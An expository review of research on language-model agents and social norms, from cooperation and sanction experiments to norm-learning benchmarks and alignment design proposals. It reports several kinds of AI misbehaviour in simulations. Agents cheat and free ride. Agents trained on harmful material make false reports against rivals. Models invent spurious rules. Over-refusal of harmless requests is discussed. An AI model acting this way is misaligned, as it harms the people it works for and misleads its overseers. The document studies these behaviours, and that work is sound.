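Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, gave seven GPT-4 agents a version of Axelrod's norms game. Each agent could take a test honestly and get about 50 points, or cheat and get about 30 more. The agents then saw and discussed the scores, and during the discussion an agent could give up 20 points to make another lose 90. Cheating was therefore worthwhile only if an agent expected to be punished less than once for every three times it cheated.

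Each agent's prompt included ratings of its boldness and vengefulness on a scale of 1 to 7. Agents punished most when both ratings were high, but even then the ten runs differed widely. In two, nobody punished anyone. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheater and another cheater retaliated. In two more, almost everyone cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished because the others saw them as disrupting order.

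Horiguchi and colleagues call this last pattern a metanorm. But under Axelrod's metanorm, agents punished those who failed to punish cheats, whereas these agents protected cheating. Their behaviour was closer to that of the players in Muscat and Athens who punished generous contributors. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether language models would start punishing on their own, because the prompt had already made them vengeful.

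In another version, the researchers described the agents' personalities in words. For 40 generations, they had GPT-4 rephrase these descriptions and passed on those of the highest scorers. Cheating remained common in one of the five runs and soon disappeared in two others.

### Do models that reason cooperate less?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would give up their own resources to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, they chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions, then decided how much of their 20 tokens to put into their group's common fund. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group.

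Agents running on Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in a similar experiment. Agents running on o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4. They usually chose the group without sanctions. One explained that contributing nothing there would maximise its own payoff, although no one had told the agents to maximise anything.

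The result is less general than the title suggests. At its low and medium settings, another reasoning model, o3-mini, rarely contributed as few as 5 tokens and mostly gave about half its tokens whatever the others did. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini's highest setting come from one run each, and all these models are now old.

Models of both kinds rewarded more often than they punished, while people had done the opposite. A reward moved one token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroyed one of the punisher's tokens and three of the target's. Groups that relied on rewards therefore wasted fewer tokens, but rewards may not deter an agent determined to free ride.

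Other experiments contradict the idea that reasoning makes models selfish. In a game about a shared natural resource, van Erven (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained to reason did better than general models of similar size. *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defected in dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reasoned first. They cooperated most when they could sign contracts or hand their decisions to a mediator.

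*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reasoning models respond more to incentives. In its donation game, a donor gives up c so that a recipient gains b, and the roles switch in the next round. If everyone stops helping known defectors, giving is worthwhile when γb ≥ c, where γ is the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with this one. If the recipient gains twice what the donor gives up, γ must therefore be at least one half. Cooperation also requires that the game has no known end. If the end were known, nobody would have a reason to give in the last round, and therefore in the one before, and so on.

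Agents could learn through gossip who had defected. Recipients told everyone how their donor had behaved, in tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Reasoning models cooperated only when a good reputation would benefit them. Non-reasoning models sometimes gave even when they had nothing to gain, though this varied by model. Without gossip, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 36 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

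### What the rules decide

Anagnou and Salge argue that the outcomes of most of these studies, like those of the naming game, largely follow from the rules the experimenters set. That is a fair criticism of any claim that the models invented cooperation. But Vallinder and Hughes used the same rules for all three models and got three different results, so the rules can't explain everything. In a simulated fishery, *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) likewise found that, when resources were scarce, outcomes depended on the model, while the number of agents instructed to be altruistic had no consistent effect.

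Selection can also change a population whose agents have no stated goal. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their written instructions, and they didn't know how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt. Each started with 1,000 units and earned 100 per answer. One market charged 500 for each wrong answer, and the other charged 1 for each token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a model's rewrite of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

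Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that charged agents for mistakes, but fell to 10 per cent in the one that charged for tokens and not for mistakes. Agents in the token market initially averaged 309 tokens per answer. An agent that kept writing this much lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents that wrote less survived longer, but they also did less of the reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

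Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. This could be luck, since there were only ten runs, or the model may tend to make instructions more thorough whenever it rewrites them. Vallinder and Hughes did not make this comparison, but they noticed that Claude newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. Part of the increase in generosity may therefore come from how Claude rewrites a strategy rather than from the success of generous agents.

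### Retold stories and things left behind

A model's slight tendency to change text in one direction can add up to a large change when the text is rewritten many times. For example, if each retelling of a story keeps 90 per cent of the shocking details and 80 per cent of the dull ones, then after five retellings about 59 per cent of the shocking details remain, compared with 33 per cent of the dull ones.

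Vallinder and Hughes describe two experiments in which language models passed stories along a chain. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield found that the models favoured social and negative information, as people do. In 2024 Perez and colleagues found that the stories changed in bursts, and that they became more alike when more of the models were connected. The preferences that models share with people fit Sperber's idea of cultural attractors, although the models could have learned them from human writing.

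A population can drift towards a favoured form without improving. *TerraLingua* (2026) lists three requirements for cumulative culture: accurate transmission, a way to keep useful changes, and further refinement or recombination of what has been kept. Most language model agents can't meet these requirements internally because their weights stay fixed. In the TerraLingua simulation, agents instead leave texts in a shared world. They need energy to survive, can reproduce, and die after a limited time, but their texts remain for others to read, change and build on.

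Some artefacts led to branching families of later ones, and the agents divided work and tried to govern themselves. Runs developed differently depending on particular inventions and ways of organising. The results support the idea that lasting artefacts help a culture accumulate, but the agents' training data already included laws and division of labour. Another language model interpreted the records, so it may also have identified familiar institutions too readily.

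*TerraLingua* also cites an experiment in which groups of models invented the most when each model was connected to only some of the others, so more contact doesn't necessarily help.

### When people learn from AI

People could learn moral standards as well as skills from AI. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) had models judge donors who had or hadn't helped someone, and calculated how much people would cooperate if they judged one another the same way. Newer models generally had standards that supported more cooperation. But nearly all the models judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested.

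Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, modelled what AI might do to the growth of human skills. They distinguish people who use it as a complement, for instance by asking for suggestions on an essay they write themselves, from people who use it as a substitute and let it write the essay. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but a few do better, and the next generation copies them. Write α for how far a typical learner falls short, β for how widely results vary, and N for the number of learners. If everyone can copy the best person, the highest skill in the population changes in each generation by an average of

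β(ln N + 0.58) − α

AI makes copying more accurate, which lowers α, but makes results more alike, which lowers β. In the main example, AI used as a complement reduces α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, and AI used as a substitute halves both. Suppose 100 people learn, and α is 2 and β is 1 without AI. The table shows the learners' average results compared with the person they copied.

| | Average learner | Best learner |
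|---|---|---|
| No AI | −1.42 | +3.18 |
| Complement | −1.05 | +3.32 |
| Substitute | −0.71 | +1.59 |

In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, people who used AI as a substitute did best on average, so others imitated them. Once everyone used AI this way, the highest skill rose only half as fast as it would have without AI. A population that began using AI as a substitute was ahead at first, but one that used it as a complement overtook it after 18 generations. When people could imitate anyone, only substitution survived. Complementary use could win if people mostly imitated members of their own group, because groups that used AI as a complement built up more skill.

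Zhong and colleagues cite experiments, including one from 2024 by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, as evidence that people who let AI produce their work end up with similar results. Those experiments support the assumption that variety shrinks, but only the model predicts the long-term decline. The model also leaves out discoveries made by AI. If people could copy those too, the highest skill might keep rising quickly even as human work became more alike.

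## Can a language model learn the unwritten rules of a new community?

A care worker on her first day knows not to shout at the residents, but she has to learn on the job when anyone may change the television channel. *NormGym* uses this kind of example to explain normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which behaviour a community enforces and to act accordingly. Two teams, both including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, tested this ability in language models in autumn 2026.

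### Knowing manners and learning rules

Language models can predict very accurately how appropriate people find everyday behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make cases such as laughing at a job interview. They asked 555 people in the United States to rate how appropriate some of these cases were, from 0 to 9, and had language models predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings, and three other models from 2025 beat 96 to 99 per cent of participants.

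The comparison favours the models somewhat, because people gave their own opinions rather than guessing the average. Someone who knows that most people dislike whistling on buses, but doesn't mind it herself, would count as less accurate. GPT-4.5 also made some odd mistakes, such as predicting a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4.

Such tests can't show how a model would cope with a custom that nobody has written about. To separate learning from recall, both teams made up silly rules. If a model enters a café where the regulars queue in a zigzag and then does the same, it probably didn't get the idea from its training text.

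### A café with a hidden norm

In *NormGym*, published in November 2026, a language model controls a newcomer on a grid laid out like a café. Between five and nine other agents, which follow simple scripts, order, sit down and leave. One of 50 hidden norms applies, from one of four families:

- Access norms restrict where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave through the bottom door.
- Procedure norms restrict how or when agents move, for instance only on even-numbered turns.
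- Coordination norms set the shape of the queue at the counter.
- Allocation norms divide up shared things, for instance by giving each shirt colour its own exit.

Any agent can break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears on it for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving, and loses 20 each time it breaks the norm. It has 200 steps to work out the norm and writes down its best guess after each step. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can learn from that agent's violations.

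In the test that follows, the newcomer keeps its last guess but can't revise it. It starts again in the same café, and then in a different place, such as a library or a bank. The researchers chose starting points and goals so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. An attempt is a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without ever breaking the norm.

| | Same café | New place |
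|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best of four small models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, when told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

In the café, GPT-5.6 Sol fell 56 percentage points short of a perfect score. Telling it the norm recovered about 47 of those points, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. Of the two best models, Opus 5 did better with queue shapes (succeeding on 66.7 per cent of attempts, against 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol), and GPT-5.6 Sol did better with allocation norms (48.5 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for Opus 5).

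People scored 88 per cent, counting only the best performance on each norm. Fifty participants each tried two of the 25 norms, or about four attempts per norm. If each participant had a 41 per cent chance of mastering a norm, at least one of four would succeed about 88 per cent of the time, so a typical participant may have done no better than Opus 5. The figure does show that people can solve most of the tasks, which is all the researchers intended.

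Reinforcement learning agents did much worse than the best language models, even after a million training steps on each norm. Without penalties, they learned to reach their goals in the café almost every time but usually broke the norm on the way. With penalties, they stood still for more than half of their steps, and their joint success rate was at most 12.7 per cent.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

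The stronger language models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps. After that, their guesses hardly improved, although they kept breaking norms and receiving crosses.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol score every guess for accuracy and measured how the scores changed after different events. Guesses improved most after the newcomer's own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without receiving a cross. Even if only one breach in ten led to a cross, the chance of seeing none in 173 breaches would be about one in 80 million. The model kept its guess until it received a cross itself. Most human participants, by contrast, said they relied on watching others,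 or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

The models' written records may explain part of this difference. Each newcomer's record covered its last ten steps and up to five earlier steps in which it had broken the norm, but it listed only the newcomer's own crosses. Other agents' crosses appeared in the picture of the current step, so a model could refer back to one later only if it had mentioned that cross in its reasoning. This gap can't easily explain why the models learned so little from compliance, since the record did list the other agents' positions.

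The models' final guesses also contained many rules that didn't exist. Of the separate rules that Opus 5 stated, 43 per cent were spurious and another 29 per cent only repeated its instructions. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added an exit route and several forbidden areas that nobody enforced. Such extra rules may do little harm in the test, because a newcomer that avoids a few permitted squares can still reach its goals.

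### Practice on other norms

The team also tried to teach normative competence to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, one family at a time. One exercise had the model choose a move that the norm allowed, and another had it judge whether someone else's move would break the norm.

The model became much better at the exercises. Its accuracy at judging moves under norms it had not trained on rose from 53 to 80 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But in the full café task, a model trained only to judge moves never succeeded. Training on both exercises worked best, but even that model succeeded in only seven of 51 attempts (13.7 per cent).

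Each exercise covered a single moment and supplied the history, but a newcomer in the café has to gather its own evidence over 200 steps. The trained models still barely changed their guesses after watching others. A larger model might benefit more from the same training.

### A debate that ignores newcomers

*Reading the Room*, published in October 2026, describes an experiment in which two established agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions with a newcomer that doesn't know their norm. If the newcomer's message follows the norm, they share their answers and reasoning. Otherwise, as a sanction, they reply only "No response." The newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gives more correct answers when the others help it, so it benefits from learning the norm.

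The researchers used 48 norms. Some require a particular symbol, phrase or length, and others require an invented word, such as "drendal" in place of "and". Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first and then takes part more and more often.

Newcomers that had only a record of their last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when the model was a version of Claude Sonnet. They also answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. Their task was in one respect harder than the café task, where the instructions told newcomers to look for a norm. The debate instructions told them only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others would not engage. A model that received no response might reasonably have tried to be clearer or more polite.

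The researchers then added a normative module, a second model that rewrites the newcomer's message before the others receive it. They built four kinds:

- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to match past conversations between the established agents, without stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first describes the norm in a sentence or two and then applies the description.
- **Contrastive** compares the established agents' messages with newcomer messages that received no response.
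- **Theory of Mind** estimates what each established agent believes the norm to be, and combines this with the newcomer's own guess.

All four methods did better than memory alone. Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61 per cent of the time on average. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the model, with the norm followed 63 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B, probably because one wrong description spoils every message that follows. More elaborate reasoning about other minds hardly helped. In a separate test on six norms, having the Theory of Mind module also estimate what the others thought of the newcomer raised compliance only from 20.0 to 21.1 per cent.

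The modules succeeded about 61 per cent of the time when they only had to insert something, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, but 17 per cent of the time when they had to use a word an exact number of times. Part of that gap probably reflects difficulty with counting rather than with learning norms. Other differences are harder to explain. Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B complied 62 per cent of the time when the norm was to begin with the invented word "gramblix", but less than 2 per cent of the time when the word was "zorbax".

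### Copying the norm and everything else

Members of a real community also have habits that nobody enforces. To imitate this, the researchers gave individual established agents their own habits, such as using a star symbol or the word "side". Newcomers could leave these out without being ignored, but they often copied them. The better a module followed the norm, the more habits it tended to copy. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Even so, the Theory of Mind and Contrastive modules copied habits somewhat less than the others did.

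Many modules scored higher on over-imitation than on following the norm, partly because the researchers counted any message containing at least one habit as over-imitation. Suppose a newcomer independently includes each of four features, one norm and three habits, in half of its messages. It treats all four features alike, but it follows the norm in 50 per cent of its messages and copies at least one habit in about 88 per cent. Still, a newcomer that could tell the norm from the habits would have followed the norm more often than it copied any one habit.

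Children copy fewer useless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage, so the researchers tested whether models would do the same. They limited newcomers' messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers and modules knew about the limit. With nearly every module, newcomers answered fewer questions correctly and followed the norm less often. With Gemma 4 31B, which had previously done best, both figures fell by more than half. The researchers conclude that the models kept copying the habits and ran out of room for the rest. This is plausible, but the sonnets may also have made a small symbol harder to notice in the established agents' messages.

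### Why did one test find less copying?

Models seem more discerning in *NormGym*'s version of this test. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never identified the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbade using a particular door. In one case, it interpreted the pauses as queueing and giving way and missed the rule about the door.

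The researchers counted successes in the café and copying in the debates, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to. A newcomer that copied the pauses in the café could still succeed if it reached both goals within 100 steps. Where the habit was to leave by the same door, the newcomer had a reason not to copy, because it had instructions about which door to use. To make the results comparable, the researchers could count how often GPT-5.6 Sol paused when the others did.

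The feedback also differed. A red cross appears immediately after one move, so it has few possible causes. "No response." follows a whole message, which may differ from an acceptable one in many ways. A newcomer that always includes the norm and three habits is never refused, so it doesn't discover that the habits are unnecessary. It could find out by leaving out one feature at a time, which would take at most three messages. But adding a star takes almost no effort, and copying everything is a sensible precaution when a mistake means losing the others' help, though this defence doesn't apply to the sonnets.

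Some of the modules also had little chance of avoiding habits. The researchers instructed Direct Edit to make messages consistent with the patterns in past conversations, so copying a star followed its instructions. The Theory of Mind module received the established agents' messages without the speakers' names, which would have been useful because both agents followed the norm, while a habit could be limited to one of them. The Contrastive module provides better evidence of a real weakness, because its instructions were to find the simplest rule that separated the two sets of messages. In one debate where the norm was to include a star, it identified the norm as saying "velmish".

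GPT-5.6 Sol is also a much stronger model than the small ones that ran the modules, and the café researchers used only norms it had already mastered when they tested it for copying. The results therefore don't show how well it would ignore irrelevant habits when it has trouble finding a norm.

### Do newcomers learn from sanctions on others?

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers adopt a population's norms by observing sanctions. The debates in *Reading the Room* can't test this, because the established agents always complied and the newcomer never saw anyone else refused. The café tests the conjecture more directly, but the results support it only weakly. Newcomers learned something from other agents' crosses, but less than from their own, and even Opus 5 failed in almost half its attempts.

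The theory's supporters could object that the newcomers' written records left out other agents' crosses. The theory defines an actor as sensitive to a sanction if adding a memory of it makes the sanctioned act less likely, and those crosses are the memories the definition concerns. Researchers could add them in the same words as the newcomer's own and see how much of the difference disappears.

If the difference remains, it will matter more for the theory's simulations, which run on language models, than for its account of people, because the human participants reported learning by watching. A simulated newcomer that learns mainly from its own punishment would break more rules than a human newcomer before fitting in, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the community needed harsher enforcement.

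Both tests also simplify what a newcomer faces. In the café, crosses are immediate, public and always correct, and the norm never changes. A new employee may have to interpret a raised eyebrow an hour after the mistake, from a colleague who is wrong about the rule. Models could therefore do worse in a real workplace than in the café. However, the newest models in *NormGym*'s results are Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol may do better. The large gap between the small models and Opus 5 suggests that general capability helps. But Opus 5 was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at queues and worse at sharing things out, so a newer model with a higher overall score could still be poor at learning some kinds of norm.

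## How should generative agents be designed to live with human norms?

A model that can't reliably work out a community's rules may still behave well if its designers specify its setting and role. Leibo and colleagues think that many chatbots go wrong because they lack this information. A user knows who she is, what she wants and whether anyone else is reading, but the chatbot often has only her messages to go on, so its developers play safe by making it sound like a company helpline. It then refuses harmless requests as well as bad ones, and Leibo and colleagues consider refusing harmless requests as much of a fault as giving offence.

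### One request in two settings

Leibo and colleagues want people to judge an AI agent's conduct by its situation and role, as they judge one another's. They also want designers to give the agent the facts it needs, including the kind of app it is running in, the region, the day's news and local holidays.

With Concordia, Google DeepMind's software library for simulating groups of language model agents, a designer can have an agent answer the theory's three questions before it acts. For example, someone might ask such an agent how the dragon in a story dies, first in a fantasy game for adults and then in a nursery school.

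| | Game for adults | Nursery school |
|---|---|---|
| Memory it retrieves | The game's rating allows graphic violence | Two children cried at last week's story |
| What kind of situation is this? | The final battle of a long quest | Story time with four-year-olds |
| What kind of person am I? | A fantasy writer | A teacher's helper |
| What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? | Describes the last blow in detail | Says that the old dragon closed its eyes |

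The same network produces both answers, but it continues a different text in each setting. If the agent had frightened the children, a developer could look through that text for the missing fact and add it, which is much quicker than retraining a model. This won't always work, because a model trained heavily to avoid gore may give the players the children's version regardless of what its memory contains.

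The agent also needs a reliable source of information about its setting. If it believed anyone who said the class was a group of adult players, one false sentence could change how it behaved. This information should therefore come from the school's software rather than from the person typing. Leibo and colleagues expect agents with better information about their setting to be harder to talk out of their role.

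Some of the most useful facts are private. Automated filters have rated posts by drag queens as highly toxic because they contain insults, although the writers and their readers understood these as affectionate jokes. A filter with information about the writers might avoid this mistake but might also learn to discriminate against them. Leibo and colleagues suggest starting with public facts, and sharing private ones with the system only where people would find that appropriate.

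Designers can also give agents a separate memory for norms. In 2024 Siyue Ren and colleagues proposed an architecture in which agents record norms in a database, spread them in conversation, check them and consult them when making plans. In a simulated town, agents built this way established norms and had fewer conflicts. People can read and correct the recorded norms, which they can't do with a network's weights. But the database can hold only explicit norms, and agents may record the wrong ones. The norm-inference modules in *Reading the Room* often copied habits that nobody enforced.

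### Letting communities shape their own systems

If many norms are implicit, as the theory claims, a company can't cover them all with a rule book. Nobody can write down exactly how rude a comedian may be, for example, and the company's staff won't know most of the communities that use its model. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose decentralised post-training, in which communities and app developers do much of the later training. One company provides a base model and remains responsible for the fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards, while others adapt their own copies. Developers in a religiously conservative country and a more secular one could start from the same model and produce comedy-writing assistants with quite different standards for a good joke.

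Each community could add explicit norms by giving the model written instructions, and implicit ones by training it further on examples. The community could also let the model keep learning from members' approval and disapproval. A disapproval button would be simple but crude, so Leibo and colleagues suggest detecting disapproval from what people write, or from their ending a conversation abruptly. They also want models to learn from seeing members criticise one another, and from records of what moderators have banned. The café experiments give some reason to doubt this, because models there learned much less from sanctions on others than from sanctions on themselves.

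People can also teach a system bad behaviour on purpose. In 2016 a group of users trained Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to make offensive remarks. Leibo and colleagues recommend checking which users are trustworthy and testing new norms before the system acts on them. The system will then adopt new norms a little later than its community does, which seems acceptable if it prevents this kind of manipulation.

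Training a shared system takes time, and members who never correct it benefit as much as those who do, which is another case of second-order free riding. Leibo and colleagues hope that people will correct the system partly to show that they belong, and that those who dislike one community's system will move to another. They acknowledge that moving may be too great a loss for someone whose friends all stay.

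Agents could give sanctions as well as receive them. An artificial teacher would have to tell off a disruptive child, and a chatbot that refuses to help with cheating already expresses a kind of disapproval. But a government could require every chatbot to correct impolite citizens, which Leibo and colleagues find disturbing. They want clear rules about who decides what a widely used model may disapprove of, because its disapproval reaches millions of people rather than the few a neighbour's would reach.

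They also expect agents to develop norms among themselves and perhaps enforce them by cutting off an offender's access to data or computing power. If people had no way to sanction these agents, the norms could drift away from human values. The naming-game experiments are another reason to watch such groups, since large ones can settle every time on a word their members did not initially prefer.

### The patchwork quilt

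Alignment usually means making an AI system act on human intentions or values. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that much thinking about alignment rests on what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. This is the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would agree on the right beliefs and values. If this is true, designers could try to find those values and build them into AI.

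Leibo and colleagues compare the assumption that all disagreements will eventually end to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replaced that axiom got other consistent geometries, which suit curved surfaces better. Similarly, a theory of AI safety can assume that some disagreements will never end. The philosopher Richard Rorty compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. Communities with different values are the patches, and courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise are the stitches.

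An agent might have to divide a bonus among a team. Some people think it fair to give everyone the same amount, others to give more to those who need it, and others to reward effort. An agent built to follow any one of these principles will seem unfair to many of the people it works for. According to Leibo and colleagues, more education and information have not ended such disagreements, and imposing one answer could become coercive.

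They add that people can't easily tell which of their own rules matter, since breaking a silly rule can bring the same punishment as breaking an important one. Designers should therefore hesitate before removing a local rule that looks pointless. Adding ash to maize, for example, would have looked pointless to anyone who didn't know it helps prevent disease.

Lasting disagreement doesn't prove that ideal reasoners would disagree, because nobody has ever reasoned under ideal conditions. Leibo and colleagues claim only that designers can do without the axiom, not that they have disproved it. Their stronger point is that companies are already releasing agents into societies that disagree, and can't wait to find out whether unlimited discussion would end the disagreement.

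### Roles instead of preferences

A designer could accept that people disagree and simply add up their preferences. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave this idea a mathematical basis. Suppose that everyone's choices, and the AI system's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility U must then be a weighted sum of the utilities of the n people:

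U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Suppose a joke would give 90 people 1 unit of pleasure each and cause 10 people 5 units of distress each. With equal weights of 1, the joke scores 90 − 50 = 40, so the system tells it. If the designers give all the weight to whoever would suffer most, the joke scores −5 and the system stays silent. But then one easily offended person could silence the system on any subject. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it assumes that someone can compare one person's distress with another's pleasure.

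*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning a system with the norms of its social role rather than with people's preferences. The paper points out that developers already do something like this. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves, much as jurors apply the law whether or not they like the result.

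The norms of a self-driving car's role include the rules of the road. For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know exactly what someone wants or pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. If a user is deciding between a career in music and one in law, the assistant should help her understand both and leave the choice to her. A good assistant also considers other people. When a furious user wants help hurting a colleague, it might refuse or try to calm him down.

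The people affected by a system would negotiate the standards for its role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is more realistic than hoping for a developer who wants to benefit all humanity equally, because even self-interested companies can gain from rules that prevent conflict. A short list of standards is also easier for people to debate and for a machine to learn than everyone's preferences about everything.

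If negotiations fail, each group can run its own system, as long as it hardly affects outsiders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least agree on minimum safety standards for systems that could seriously harm outsiders. A designer can also ask what people would have agreed to if they had discussed the matter, but a designer with a product to sell may be too quick to conclude that they would have consented.

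This proposal resembles the quilt but is more demanding. Leibo and colleagues observe that coercion, self-interest or inertia can hold a society together, as can people's respect for its procedures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that people could fairly agree to. A caste system that nobody dares to challenge may be stable, but it would not meet this requirement.

### Someone to ask

A firm tells its purchasing agent to compare suppliers on price, quality and delivery. A local politician then urges the agent not to buy from a company that opposed her re-election. The agent's instructions don't mention politicians, and no set of instructions could cover every such case.

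People fill these gaps by predicting how courts, customers and colleagues would react. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *Reading the Room*, and her colleagues want agents to do the same, which takes normative competence. They also want new institutions that agents can consult. For example, a trade association could set up a panel to publish standards and sample decisions, and answer an agent's question while the agent is still considering the order. Public procedures would determine who sits on such panels, as they do for juries, so that AI developers could not choose the members.

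Hadfield and her colleagues think agents should help with enforcement too, for instance by refusing to deal with a firm that ignores court orders. Such a firm may now lose customers who disapprove. If agents replaced those customers and looked only at prices, the firm would have less reason to obey the courts.

Looking up a standard should be easier than inferring it from a few refusals, so these institutions could help most while agents' normative competence remains poor. They would also concentrate power, because a company that captured the panel could influence every agent that relied on it, whereas bribing one purchasing manager would influence only one firm.

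### When agents report one another

Agents that can enforce norms can also abuse that power. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt had agents compete for 15 rounds in simulations of marketing products on social media, running chatbot services or fishing in a shared lake. Half of the agents were well behaved. The others misbehaved, either because of their prompts or because the researchers had trained them on harmful material unrelated to the simulations, such as bad medical advice. Any agent could report another, and under the simplest scheme a reported agent lost all further rewards.

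Under this scheme, rule-abiding agents in the marketing and chatbot simulations lost their rewards nearly as fast as offenders. Agents trained on harmful material often made false reports, although nobody had trained them to do so. In the fishing simulation, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because they had their own reasons to stop others from overfishing. But when agents were prompted to win aggressively, false reports eliminated most of the fishing population within three rounds.

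Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check each report, which improved results in all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. They also tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. That worked extremely well in some cases but worse than chance in one, since honest agents make mistakes too. The most dependable scheme gave each agent a reliability score,

r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

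where v is the number of its reports that passed the check, f is the number that failed, and k sets how heavily failures count. Everyone starts with a score of 2/3. The scheme checks an accused agent only when the scores of those who have reported it add up to at least 2/3.

When k = 3, an agent with six valid reports and one false one has a score of 8/12, so its report alone can still start a check. An agent with five valid and five false reports has a score of 7/53, or about 0.13, and even five such agents reporting the same rival could not start a check. Because each false report counts for more than the last, an agent can't protect its score by mixing valid and false reports in a fixed proportion.

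In 11 of the 12 combinations, the scheme ranked first or second at removing offenders while sparing others. It often needed fewer checks than verifying every report would have, because it ignored agents that had lied repeatedly. But the simulations were simpler than a real market. Ye and Steinhardt divided agents into good and bad, and did not test what would happen if an agent tried to fool the model that checked the reports.

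Removing an offender works even if the offender learns nothing. This may matter a good deal, because Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, found that sanctions in a simulated town did not deter the agent that was sanctioned most often. That agent had a prompt that encouraged it to offend, and it received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study.

### Persons without minds

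A reliability score doesn't work if an agent can drop its name and return as a newcomer with a score of 2/3. Courts would have a similar problem with an agent that had no fixed identity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a person as an addressable bundle of rights and responsibilities. "Addressable" means that others can identify the person, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. A company is addressable because it has to register, and an AI agent could be made addressable through a registered or cryptographic identity.

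Leibo and colleagues ask which rights and responsibilities it would be useful to assign to an AI system, rather than whether it is conscious or rational enough to be a person. They think these can be assigned separately. Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom had shown that property rights can be held separately, so that someone may use a piece of land but not sell it. In the same way, an AI agent might be able to sign contracts and be held responsible for damage without having a vote.

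An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running for years after its owner dies. If it then caused a serious loss, there would be nobody to sue. Maritime law deals with a similar problem. When a ship causes damage, its owner may be abroad or hidden behind several companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could seize an ownerless agent's funds or stop its software.

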